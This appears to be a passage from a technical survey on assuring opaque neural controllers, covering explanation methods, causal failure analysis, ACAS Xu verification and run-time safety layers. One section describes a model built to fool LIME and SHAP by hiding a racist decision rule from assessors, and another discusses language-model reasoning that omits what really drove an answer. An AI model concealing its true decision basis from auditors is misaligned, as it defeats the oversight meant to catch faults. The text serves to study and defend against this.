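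They also take the examples as evidence of robustness, because at least five features had to change to reverse the prediction. However, five is only the smallest number among three examples, and the search might not have found the smallest possible change. They acknowledge that one patient is too few to establish robustness.

### Causal explanations of a failure

An investigator usually starts with a failure and a long list of things that might have contributed to it. The ordinary test of a cause is whether the event would have happened without it. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates where this test fails with an example of two arsonists who drop matches in a forest. Either match is enough to start the fire. The forest would have burned without the first arsonist, and also without the second, so the test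 identifies neither as a cause. The same problem arises in the first reactor controller, where either pressure or temperature alone is enough to cause the failure.

Elimelech and colleagues use a theory of "actual causality", which handles such cases. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) extends their work by separating two kinds of explanation. A sufficient explanation is a set of elements that reproduces the failure when everything else is absent. A necessary explanation is a set whose removal from the original scene changes the outcome. Both must be minimal, meaning no smaller part of the set would do. An element's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it.

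Applied to the two reactor controllers, with both readings high, these definitions separate what the Shapley values cannot.

| | Trips if either is high | Trips only if both are high |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Sufficient explanations | Pressure alone; temperature alone | Both together |
| Necessary explanations | Both together | Pressure alone; temperature alone |
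| Degree of responsibility | 0.5 each | 1 each |

Yaacov and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track with obstacles. In one crash, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were enough to cause it. Removing obstacle 3 did not prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 were also enough, but removing both 1 and 3 did. An engineer who wants to reproduce the crash for debugging needs a set that is enough to cause it, such as 3, 5 and 6, but needs a set like 1 and 3 to know what would have avoided it.

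Testing every set of obstacles takes too long, so the algorithm first removes random sets and reruns the simulation. It estimates each obstacle's responsibility from the smallest sets whose removal changes the outcome. It then removes obstacles in order of responsibility until the outcome changes, and puts back any it did not need to remove. The algorithm treats the neural network as a black box, so an investigator needs a simulator that reproduces the failure but no access to the network's parameters.

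The researchers collected 100 crashes on each of 15 track designs in two driving simulators, LiteRacer and the more demanding MetaDrive, with 15 to 19 obstacles per track. The algorithm always needed fewer simulation runs than an exhaustive search, but the size of the reduction varied. It cut the number of runs from 300 to 66 on one LiteRacer track with 18 obstacles, and only from 340 to 324 on MetaDrive's curved track with 19 obstacles.

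They then generated counterfactuals by moving only the obstacles in a necessary explanation. With 400 simulation runs per crash, this method avoided every crash in LiteRacer, but so did moving obstacles at random. In MetaDrive, it succeeded more often than random search and DeCaF, an earlier method that learns from past successes and failures, though no method always succeeded. Its main advantage was that it changed the scene less. On MetaDrive's mixed track with 19 obstacles, the average distance from the original scene was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for DeCaF and 0.29 for random search.

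The definition requires only that the car no longer fails in the same way, so hitting a different obstacle counts as a changed outcome, and an investigator should check that the altered run is safe. The simulations also had no random variation or moving obstacles, whereas a grid has changing demand and noisy meters. The method identifies which obstacles mattered but not why the network steered as it did, so an engineer still has to find the flaw.

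Removing an obstacle is also a drastic change when moving it slightly might have prevented the failure. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues therefore weight responsibility by how far the inputs must move to avoid the failure (*Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, 2026). This suits control systems, where most inputs are measurements. A meter error of 2 MW can be as necessary for a bad recommendation as one of 200 MW, but the two suggest very different repairs.

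### Testing fidelity and stability

Engineers can test an explanation's fidelity by using it to predict the model's output and then running the model. If an operator would read "pressure: 0.5" as meaning that normal pressure would halve the trip signal, the prediction is 0.5. The first reactor controller still outputs 1 at normal pressure, so the explanation fails for that use. For the grid company's network, a tester could change the reading that an explanation ranks highest, and then one it ranks near the bottom. If the explanations are faithful, the first change should alter the recommendation much more often over many cases.

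An explanation method is stable if it gives similar explanations for similar cases that the model treats alike. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) cites findings that a small change to an input can greatly alter some explanations while the model's prediction stays the same. The grid company could add random errors to the meter readings, within each meter's stated accuracy, and check that the same meters stay at the top of the list. An operator can't use listed reasons that change every few seconds while the recommendation and the grid stay the same.

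An explanation that never changes when the input changes slightly would also be faulty. If the pressure is just above its limit, a tiny drop can clear the trip and change the right advice. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that attributions which vary smoothly can give the wrong direction of change near such a boundary. Testers should therefore count a changed explanation as a failure only when the model's behaviour around the case has stayed the same.

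### Does the explanation depend on the model?

An explanation of a network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing the parameters of image classifiers with random values, layer by layer, starting from the output. Saliency maps made with plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer to mark important regions. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during backpropagation, hardly changed.

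A second test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the labels, reaching more than 95 per cent accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

These failures were hard to detect by looking at the maps. Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after several layers had been randomised, although the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original. Adebayo and colleagues found that an edge detector, which traces outlines without using the network, produces similar pictures. A map that neatly outlines a pedestrian may therefore reflect the edges in the photograph rather than what the network has learned.

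*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later reported that the outcome of the parameter test depends on the data. Guided Backpropagation passed when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. A carmaker should therefore run the tests on its own task instead of relying on a published list of good and bad methods. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to networks that locate objects in images, which is closer to what a car needs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the parameter test to a new image classifier and finds little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation.

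Passing this test shows only that an explanation depends on the network's parameters. A method that used the parameters to seed a random colouring of pixels would pass and explain nothing. The test takes little effort, so the company can run it first and reject any method that fails on the company's own task.

### Explanations that a supplier can manipulate

LIME and SHAP work by running the model on altered inputs, many of which don't resemble real data. Slack and colleagues exploited this by building a system that detected whether each input was real or altered. It used a racist model, which predicted reoffending purely from race, for real cases and a harmless model based on an irrelevant feature for altered ones.

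On the COMPAS data, LIME then ranked the irrelevant feature first for every person in the test set. The version built to fool SHAP moved the top score away from race for 84 per cent of them. The LIME version still made the same decisions as the racist model for 100 per cent of people, and the SHAP version did so for 91 per cent. A supplier could use the same trick to hide a grid network's dependence on an unreliable meter from an assessor who can only submit inputs and read outputs.

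An explanation can also mislead without any intent to deceive. If LIME alters each meter reading independently of the others, it may produce a case in which 430 MW flows through a line whose breakers are open. The network's training data contained no such state, so its output there is arbitrary, and an explanation built on many such cases describes behaviour that will never occur in service.

The grid company might help with both problems by altering demand and breaker positions in a simulator, running a load-flow calculation, and giving the network the resulting readings. These readings would at least be physically possible, and the attack failed when the hidden component could not tell altered cases from real ones. Researchers are also working on defences within the explanation methods. For example, *SHLIME* (2025), named after the two methods, aims to foil this attack.

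### Why attributions can be no better than guessing

The two reactor controllers had identical scores but responded in opposite ways to a lower pressure. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is general among attribution methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline. It is linear if, when the model adds up separate effects of its inputs, the method scores each input as if it were the only one.

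An engineer might want to use the scores to predict whether raising one input will raise the output. But any set of scores can come from a model whose output rises or from one whose output falls, so no rule based on the scores alone can guarantee better results than tossing a coin. The proof assumes that the models can represent fairly complicated functions, as neural networks can. It doesn't apply to linear models, where the scores correctly show whether the output will rise.

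An explanation method that can't be guaranteed to work for every possible model might still work on the networks that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets, with ten networks for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment, both at finding the direction in which to change an input and at finding inputs that the network ignored. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. This is mildly encouraging for controllers that read a few dozen sensors, but an engineer can't tell from these results beforehand whether a method will work on a particular network.

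Their alternative is to define a precise question and run the model many times to answer it. For example, an engineer may want to know whether changing ten inputs by up to 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. If the output can't change faster than its inputs do, about 20,000 runs will detect such an effect more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. That takes 20 seconds at a millisecond per run. For a single input, five runs are enough under their formula (1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92). The number of runs rises steeply as more inputs change together, so this method suits a specific question about a few meters better than a general search across the grid.

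Another option is to score related inputs as a group. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when inputs are correlated, ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple functions, but that group scores can succeed. In the first reactor controller, a single score of 1 for "pressure and temperature together" would at least not imply that lowering one of them would help.

### What explanations add to the evidence for safety

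Despite these problems, Jia and colleagues conclude that explanation methods are valuable for safety assurance but not sufficient by themselves. They had reason to use an opaque model for the ventilator task, because its area under the ROC curve was 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree.

The researchers used one method to investigate the training data. Some patients had needed a breathing tube again within 48 hours of its removal, perhaps because doctors had removed it too early. The researchers trained one network with these patients and one without, and chose a test patient on whom the two disagreed. They then estimated how much each training case had helped or harmed the prediction. Three of the 15 most harmful cases were patients who had needed the tube again, and the researchers left that group out of the final network's training data. One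 test patient is weak evidence, but the method pointed to a specific problem that they could check by retraining.

They also ranked the network's inputs by importance, averaged over all patients. Sedation level and the oxygen fraction ranked highest, while age, gender and ethnicity scored close to zero. Clinicians found this sensible, but their agreement shows only that the ranking is plausible, not that it is faithful to the network. An average can hide a large effect on a few patients, and the impossibility result is a reason not to treat a score near zero as proof that an input has no effect. The researchers could test whether age has an effect by changing each patient's recorded age and running the network again.

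Explanations seem more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. If a ranking gives surprising weight to one meter, engineers can alter that meter's reading, rerun the network, and confirm or dismiss the fault. If the ranking looks reasonable, they have learned little about the states they haven't examined. Jia and colleagues still expect performance tests, software checks and often clinical trials.

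There is also no agreed way to grade explanations, so a supplier can't cite a standard score. Jia and colleagues note that plain gradients passed Adebayo's tests but did not stand out in another evaluation, which favoured GradCAM. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* reviewed 105 studies and found neither a formal nor a de facto standard for evaluating systems that explain themselves.

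### Advisers built on language models

A large language model can recommend a switching action and write out reasons that read like a colleague's explanation, which an operator can follow without training in attribution scores. The model generates these reasons in the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing in that process guarantees that they determined the recommendation. Even when the model writes its reasoning before its answer, the answer may depend on something in the input that does not appear in the reasoning.

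The grid company can test the model's written reasoning as it would any other explanation. It could add an irrelevant note to the input, such as "the day shift prefers breaker 12", and count how often the recommendation switches to breaker 12. If the stated reasons rarely mention the note in those cases, they omit something that affected the answer. A tester could also change the line's load in the written reasoning from 430 MW to 380 MW and let the model continue from there. If the model still recommends relieving the overload that the edit removed, the reasoning had little influence on the result.

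The stated reasons can still contain claims worth checking. If the model writes that the switching will reduce the flow to 370 MW, the operator can run the load-flow calculation to verify this.

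## Proving properties of a neural network controller

Even with a faithful explanation of one recommendation, the grid company doesn't know what the neural network will do in states nobody has examined. A mathematical proof can cover every state in a chosen region. An engineer specifies something the controller must never do, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that no input in the region makes it happen. The proof justifies the controller's behaviour without explaining why the network makes its choices. Verification works on an opaque model because the verifier needs only the model's parameters.

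### What a verifier checks

A property consists of an input region and a forbidden output. For the overloaded line, the region might be every combination of normal meter readings in which the line carries between 400 and 500 MW, and the forbidden output might be a recommendation to wait. The verifier searches the region for an input that produces the forbidden output. If it finds one, the engineer can confirm the counterexample by running it through the network. If the verifier proves that there is none, the property holds throughout the region. If it runs out of time, the property is neither proved nor disproved.

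Most of this work concerns networks made of ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs, passes on the sum if it is positive, and outputs zero otherwise. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, illustrate their verifier on a network with one input *x* and two such units:

h₁ = max(0, *x*)

h₂ = max(0, −*x*)

*y* = h₁ + h₂

Suppose that *x* lies between −1 and 1, and that the property forbids any output *y* above 1.5. The crudest method bounds each of the two units separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so the method bounds *y* between 0 and 2. The upper bound exceeds 1.5, so the result is inconclusive. The method does not account for the fact that the two units can never both equal 1.

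Splitting the problem into two cases proves the property. If *x* is zero or more, the second unit outputs zero and *y* = *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is negative, the first unit outputs zero and *y* = −*x*, which is also at most 1.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. For *x* between −1 and 1, h₁ never exceeds the line (*x* + 1)/2, and h₂ never exceeds the line (1 − *x*)/2. The two lines add up to 1 for every *x*, so *y* cannot exceed 1. This bound is tighter than the crude one because it accounts for the units sharing an input.

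Each split doubles the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and his colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

Reluplex therefore puts off splitting. It adapts the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, and lets a unit's output differ from the value its input should produce until it can repair the mismatch.

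To find out whether the small network can output at least 0.5 when *x* is between 0 and 1, Reluplex starts with every value at zero. It raises *y* to 0.5, then h₁ to match *y*, then *x* to match h₁. All the equations now hold, so it has found such an input without splitting any units. In larger networks it splits a unit only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the units was enough to settle the rest.

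### ACAS Xu and its 45 networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises the aircraft that carries it (the ownship) how to turn when another aircraft (the intruder) comes near. Its designers calculated the best advisory for each kind of encounter in advance and stored the results in a lookup table. The table needs more than 2 GB of memory, which is a problem for certified avionics, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it. The networks are opaque, but together they take up less than 3 MB. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that such networks performed as well as the table in simulation.

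Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The choice of network depends on the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and on the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which the designers divided into nine steps, so there are 45 networks. The network scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns at 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

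Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some of them on many networks.

| Property | Networks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant and much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41; out of time on 4 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1; counterexamples for 35 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
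| 4. Slower intruder straight ahead, moving away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| 5. Near intruder approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left: weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |
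| 9. Nearby intruder after a weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved |
| 10. Far-away intruder after a strong left: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |

The checks for property 1 alone took 394,517 seconds, or about four and a half days.

The counterexample to property 8 was an input on which the network did not match the table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. They judged the 35 failures of property 2 acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory and may do so even when the intruder is far away. A counterexample can therefore result from a badly written property rather than a fault in the network. But a supplier has an interest in reaching that conclusion, so an assessor should ask for written reasons and a corrected property that the network satisfies.

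The short descriptions in the table are also much broader than the proofs. Property 3 covers only intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, with the ownship flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. At a combined 1,940 feet per second, the aircraft cover 1,800 feet in 0.93 seconds. If they are at the same altitude, a turn of 3 degrees per second comes too late, so they can collide even when the network satisfies the property.

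### Collisions despite verified outputs

All ten properties concern a single output, and engineers call checking them open-loop verification. Closed-loop verification also covers how the aircraft moves after each advisory and what the networks advise next. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that nobody had proved that the 45 networks would prevent every collision. Bak and Tran tried to prove this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022).

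They made the task easier by assuming perfect sensors, an ownship that follows every advisory at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Their method works backwards from a collision:

1. Divide all the states in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and within 500 feet of each other into small sets. The first attempt used 1,267,200 sets.
2. For each set and each advisory, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
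3. Run the networks on those earlier states and keep the ones in which they would have given that advisory.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the system's range.

If the search goes beyond that range, it has found a route from an ordinary starting position to a collision. Bak and Tran round the positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so the third step only requires running the networks on a finite list of inputs. They then replay each collision on the original networks, without rounding.

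The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. In one case, the networks commanded a turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but the slow ownship could not get clear in time. In a tail chase, the ownship was already leaving the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. A third encounter lasted 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right as the direction to the intruder passed from −180 to +180 degrees. These values describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision.

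This is consistent with the earlier proofs, which cover only what a network may advise at one moment in a limited region. A series of advisories can lead to a collision without violating any of the proven properties.

Simulation would have been a poor substitute for the search. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, 1.5 million random encounters contained about 17 collisions on average. When their vertical separation was shrinking, the average was 0.07, so a tester would need to simulate about 21 million encounters to expect one collision.

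Bak and Tran proved the system safe for ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, in 32 minutes. However, the proof applies to the version with rounded inputs and checks for collisions only once a second. Aircraft closing at more than 1,000 feet per second could cross the danger zone between checks, though Bak and Tran say existing methods could close this gap. The networks were also an early prototype, and the results do not show whether the original table would have avoided the same collisions.

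### How rounding can undo a proof

Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers keep a limited number of digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which equals 1. In double precision, rounding downwards, a computer that works from left to right gets 0 because it cannot store 2⁵³ + 1, while one that subtracts first gets 1. Two processors that add the same terms in a different order can therefore get different outputs from the same network. The paper argues that verifiers should examine the deployed network rather than prove properties of an ideal one.

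In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that floating-point error matters in practice by finding inputs that violated a verifier's claims about a trained network. Reluplex is also vulnerable to such error. It measures its accumulated rounding error and rebuilds its equations when the error grows too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result.

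A safety margin can keep rounding errors from invalidating a proof. The two-unit network's output never exceeds 1, so an error of one millionth could break a limit of exactly 1 but not a limit of 1.5. In ACAS Xu, the advisory depends on which score is lowest, so engineers should prove a bound on the rounding error on the aircraft's processor, and prove that the right advisory's score is lower than the others by more than that bound.

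Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) compared 13 tools. Eight gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, did so once, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. Vibecheck, which came second, had no such failures, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code.

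A clean record is only modest reassurance, because the organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance and may notice a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. They eventually want to require each tool to write out its proof so that a separate program can check it. An assessor would then have to trust only the checker, which could be much simpler than the verifier.

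### Properties that nobody can write down

Engineers can easily state input regions for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. A power grid also has measurable inputs. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a neural network predicts how to run a grid, and added layers calculate how far that prediction violates the limits on line flows, voltages and generators. The verifier treats the original network and the added layers as one network and checks the worst violation over a range of demand. The grid company could try the same approach to check that no recommended switching leaves a line above its rating, but its version would also have to represent how each breaker changes the grid.

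The desired behaviour of a camera-based system is harder to specify. A carmaker wants its network to detect every pedestrian, but nobody can define which of all the possible 307,200-pixel images contain one. Researchers usually prove local robustness instead, which means that the output for a particular photograph stays the same when its pixels change slightly. One benchmark allows each pixel to change by 1/255 of its range, and another allows camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof does not establish that the original output was correct, or that the network would detect the same pedestrian in a different coat.

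Some researchers avoid the problem by adding a network that generates the images. In one benchmark, this network generates an image of the view from a car, given the distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image. Engineers can then write the property that the estimate should be close to the distance given to the first network. But the proof covers only the images that the first network can generate, and only testing can show how well those represent what a real camera sees.

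### What verifiers can handle in 2026

In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94 per cent), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The track had 24 benchmarks, up from 16 the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The best tools combine straight-line bounds, like those for the two-unit network, with case splitting, and run on graphics processors.

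The researchers who propose benchmarks choose the networks and often simplify them, so the 94 per cent is not a success rate for networks in service. The table shows the range of network sizes.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | The closed loop is stable |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The closed loop stays within its safety limits |
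| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The ten Reluplex properties |
| Power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | Violations of grid limits stay within a tolerance |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Small pixel changes do not alter the label |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to between one and all of the pixels do not alter the label |

A network can appear in the competition even if no tool settled every problem about it. A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard a property is to verify. Reluplex ran out of time on property 7 for a network with only 300 units, because the input region included every distance, direction and speed in the operating range. A verifier has far less to consider when only one pixel can change, even in a huge network. The closed-loop benchmarks, which come closest to what a safety engineer needs to know, use the smallest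 networks.

Verifiers can run out of time even on networks that researchers have trained specifically to be provable. On six such image classifiers, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each. For the hardest classifier, it failed on 14 per cent of the problems.

These benchmarks do not cover advisers built on large language models. The classifiers checked in the competition's language benchmark have about 4,000 parameters and take as input 30 numbers representing a sentence. The proof does not extend to the language model that produces those numbers.

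### Keeping part of the table as a fallback

ACAS Xu allows another approach because the correct advisories already exist in a table. Engineers can find the inputs on which a network disagrees with the table and keep the table's entries for those inputs. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built such hybrids for HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems that give horizontal and vertical advisories. They ran the networks at every grid point in the tables and stored each point where the advisory was wrong. In flight, the hybrid would round its measurements to the nearest grid point and use the network only if that point was not in the stored list.

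The hybrid therefore matches the table at every grid point, however inaccurate the network is, but a less accurate network makes the stored list longer. The HCAS networks were right at 99.65 per cent of points, and the hybrid took up 4.76 MiB. The VCAS networks were right at 97.77 per cent, but that hybrid needed 222.83 MiB, almost all of it for the stored list.

Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB or more that a table for ACAS X, the wider family of systems, would need. HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems, with about 2.2 million and 36.5 million grid points. A plain array that stores the best advisory for each point in one byte would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. It would give the same advisories as the hybrids in less memory and without a neural network, although they estimate that tighter storage would reduce the VCAS hybrid to about 20 MiB.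 Compression would matter more for the full ACAS Xu, which they estimate at about 1.2 billion points for each part of the system, but they caution that its hybrid would also be considerably larger.

The guarantee is also weaker between grid points. The original table-based systems interpolate between neighbouring entries, so rounding to the nearest one may produce a different advisory. An earlier hybrid for ACAS Xu avoided this by dividing the inputs into boxes, using verifiers to check that the network matched the table throughout each box, and keeping the table's entries for any box that failed. But its developers did this for only one pair of aircraft speeds and one value of the time to loss of vertical separation.

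Matching the table does not prove that the aircraft will avoid each other, since the hybrid would reproduce any mistake in the table. Bak and Tran's backward search could test whether the aircraft avoid each other, because a system that rounds its inputs has a finite number of cases to run.

The grid company has no such table for its neural network. If the network reads 130 meters, even a table that recorded each reading only as "high" or "low" would need 2¹³⁰ entries, or about 10³⁹. The company would instead have to check whether each action is safe at the time the network recommends it, as the operator's load-flow calculation does.

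## Limiting an opaque controller with a trusted safety layer

A safety layer makes such a check automatically. It sits between the neural network and the actuators, passes on safe actions and replaces unsafe ones, unlike the monitors in EASA's objectives, which warn a person. Engineers call this run-time assurance, because part of the evidence for safety comes from checks made while the plant runs rather than from a proof completed before deployment.

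*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that the safety layer works the same way whatever controller it guards. Verifying the layer therefore gets no harder as the network grows, and engineers need not repeat the verification when the supplier retrains the network. The paper adds that engineers still need some confidence in the network itself.

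### Handing over in time

A common design is the Simplex architecture. It combines an advanced controller that performs well but has no safety guarantee, a simple backup controller, and a monitor that switches between them. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and others, and the idea of using "simplicity to control complexity" to Sha in 2001. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies the design to deep learning, engineers originally used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running.

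The monitor must act before the plant reaches its limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet hit the wall, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. Engineers therefore look for the recoverable states, which are those from which the backup can keep the plant within its limits indefinitely.

At each step, the monitor predicts the state that the advanced controller's action would produce. If that state is recoverable, the action goes ahead. If not, the backup takes over from the current state, which is recoverable because the monitor approved the step that led to it. The guarantee holds if the plant starts in a recoverable state and the monitor's model of the plant is accurate.

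Engineers can work out the recoverable states in advance, but this is often impractical for a plant with many variables. The alternative is to simulate the backup's response at every step, although predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go.

The grid company could use this design if it let its network operate the breakers directly. The load-flow calculation would be part of the monitor, but a backup is harder to find. Leaving the breakers alone would not work as a backup when the line already carries 430 MW. The company would need a simple procedure that reliably brings the flow below 400 MW, such as reducing the output of certain generators.

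### When the layer must act

In a hypothetical example, a learned controller sets the flow of water into a tank whose water level must not exceed 5.0 m. The tank has a floor area of 2 m² and a maximum inflow of 0.1 m³/s, so the level can rise by up to 0.1 / 2 = 0.05 m per second. The backup controller closes the inlet valve, which takes 10 seconds.

In the worst case, no water leaves the tank and the inflow continues at the full rate until the valve has shut. The level then rises by another 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 m, so the layer must start to close the valve at 4.5 m. If the level sensor can be wrong by 0.1 m, the water may already be at 4.5 m when the sensor reads 4.4 m, so the layer must act at that reading.

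These figures assume continuous checking. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to allow for the time between checks, which is to add a margin based on the fastest possible change and the length of a time step. If the layer checks the tank once a second, the extra margin is 0.05 m, and the threshold falls to 4.35 m.

Each margin reduces the usable capacity. A threshold of 4.4 m leaves at least 12 per cent of the permitted volume unused. If the valve closes at a steady rate, only half as much water enters while it moves, and the threshold could rise to 4.65 m. The engineers would need evidence that the valve still closes steadily when old or dirty.

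### When the measurement is wrong

Suppose the plant owner replaces the level sensor with a camera and a neural network that estimates the level from its images. Foam on the water makes the estimate 0.8 m too low. The layer closes the valve as designed when the estimate reaches 4.4 m, but the water is already at 5.2 m and can reach 5.7 m.

The monitor and the backup both worked correctly. The guarantee failed because the measurement error exceeded the assumed maximum of 0.1 m. An estimate 0.8 m too high would be safe but wasteful, since the layer would shut the valve when the water was at only 3.6 m.

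A threshold of 3.7 m would allow for an error of 0.8 m but make 26 per cent of the tank's capacity unusable. It would help only if the engineers could show that the error never exceeds 0.8 m, which is difficult for a network that reads images. They could also reject estimates that change implausibly fast. If the outlet can lower the level by no more than 0.05 m per second, a real fall of 0.8 m takes at least 16 seconds, so a sudden fall of that size in the estimate must be an error. This check would miss an error that grew slowly. A better remedy is a float switch that closes the valve without using the network's estimate.

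### Changing the action as little as possible

Switching to a backup is abrupt, since a learned controller that requests slightly too much water gets none at all. Control barrier functions allow a smaller correction. Ames, Xu and colleagues developed the method with cars in mind (*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, 2016).

Engineers choose a function h(*x*) that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Suppose that the state of the plant changes at the rate f(*x*) + B(*x*)*u*, where *u* is the action. The action must then satisfy

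∇h(*x*)ᵀ (f(*x*) + B(*x*)*u*) ≥ −α h(*x*).

The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. The condition lets h fall quickly when it is large, far from the limit, but not fall any further once it reaches zero at the limit. As *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) sets out, a filter that enforces this condition keeps the plant in the safe set, provided that the plant starts there and some available action always satisfies the condition.

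At every step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*_learned‖² subject to the condition above.

If the learned action satisfies the condition, the solution is that same action. Otherwise, the solution is the closest action that does.

For the tank, let h be 5.0 minus the level *L*. An inflow *q* reduces h by *q*/2 every second, so the condition becomes *q* ≤ 2α(5.0 − *L*). The table uses α = 0.1 per second and a learned controller that always requests 0.07 cubic metres per second.

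| Level (m) | Greatest inflow the condition allows (m³/s) | Inflow after filtering (m³/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 4.5 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 4.8 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 4.9 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5.0 | 0 | 0 |

The remaining gap can shrink by at most 10 per cent per second, so the level approaches 5.0 m without passing it.

With a larger α, the filter overrides the learned controller later, but the valve may then be too slow. If the valve closes steadily over 10 seconds, the inflow can fall by 0.01 cubic metres per second every second, which is just fast enough for α = 0.1. With α = 0.5, the filter allows the full inflow until the level reaches 4.9 m. The inflow must then fall five times faster than the valve can reduce it, so the level reaches 5.15 m.

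A safety filter's optimisation problem sometimes has no solution that respects both the safety condition and the actuator's limits. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that identify where a solution exists for certain linear systems. An assessor should ask for evidence that a solution exists, because the filter gives no guarantee without one.

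A filtered plant can stay safe but fail at its task. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses filtered systems that settle in an unwanted state or repeat a cycle forever. For example, a robot heading for a target behind a wall may stop in front of the wall, because stopping is the smallest safe change the filter can make to the command to drive straight ahead.

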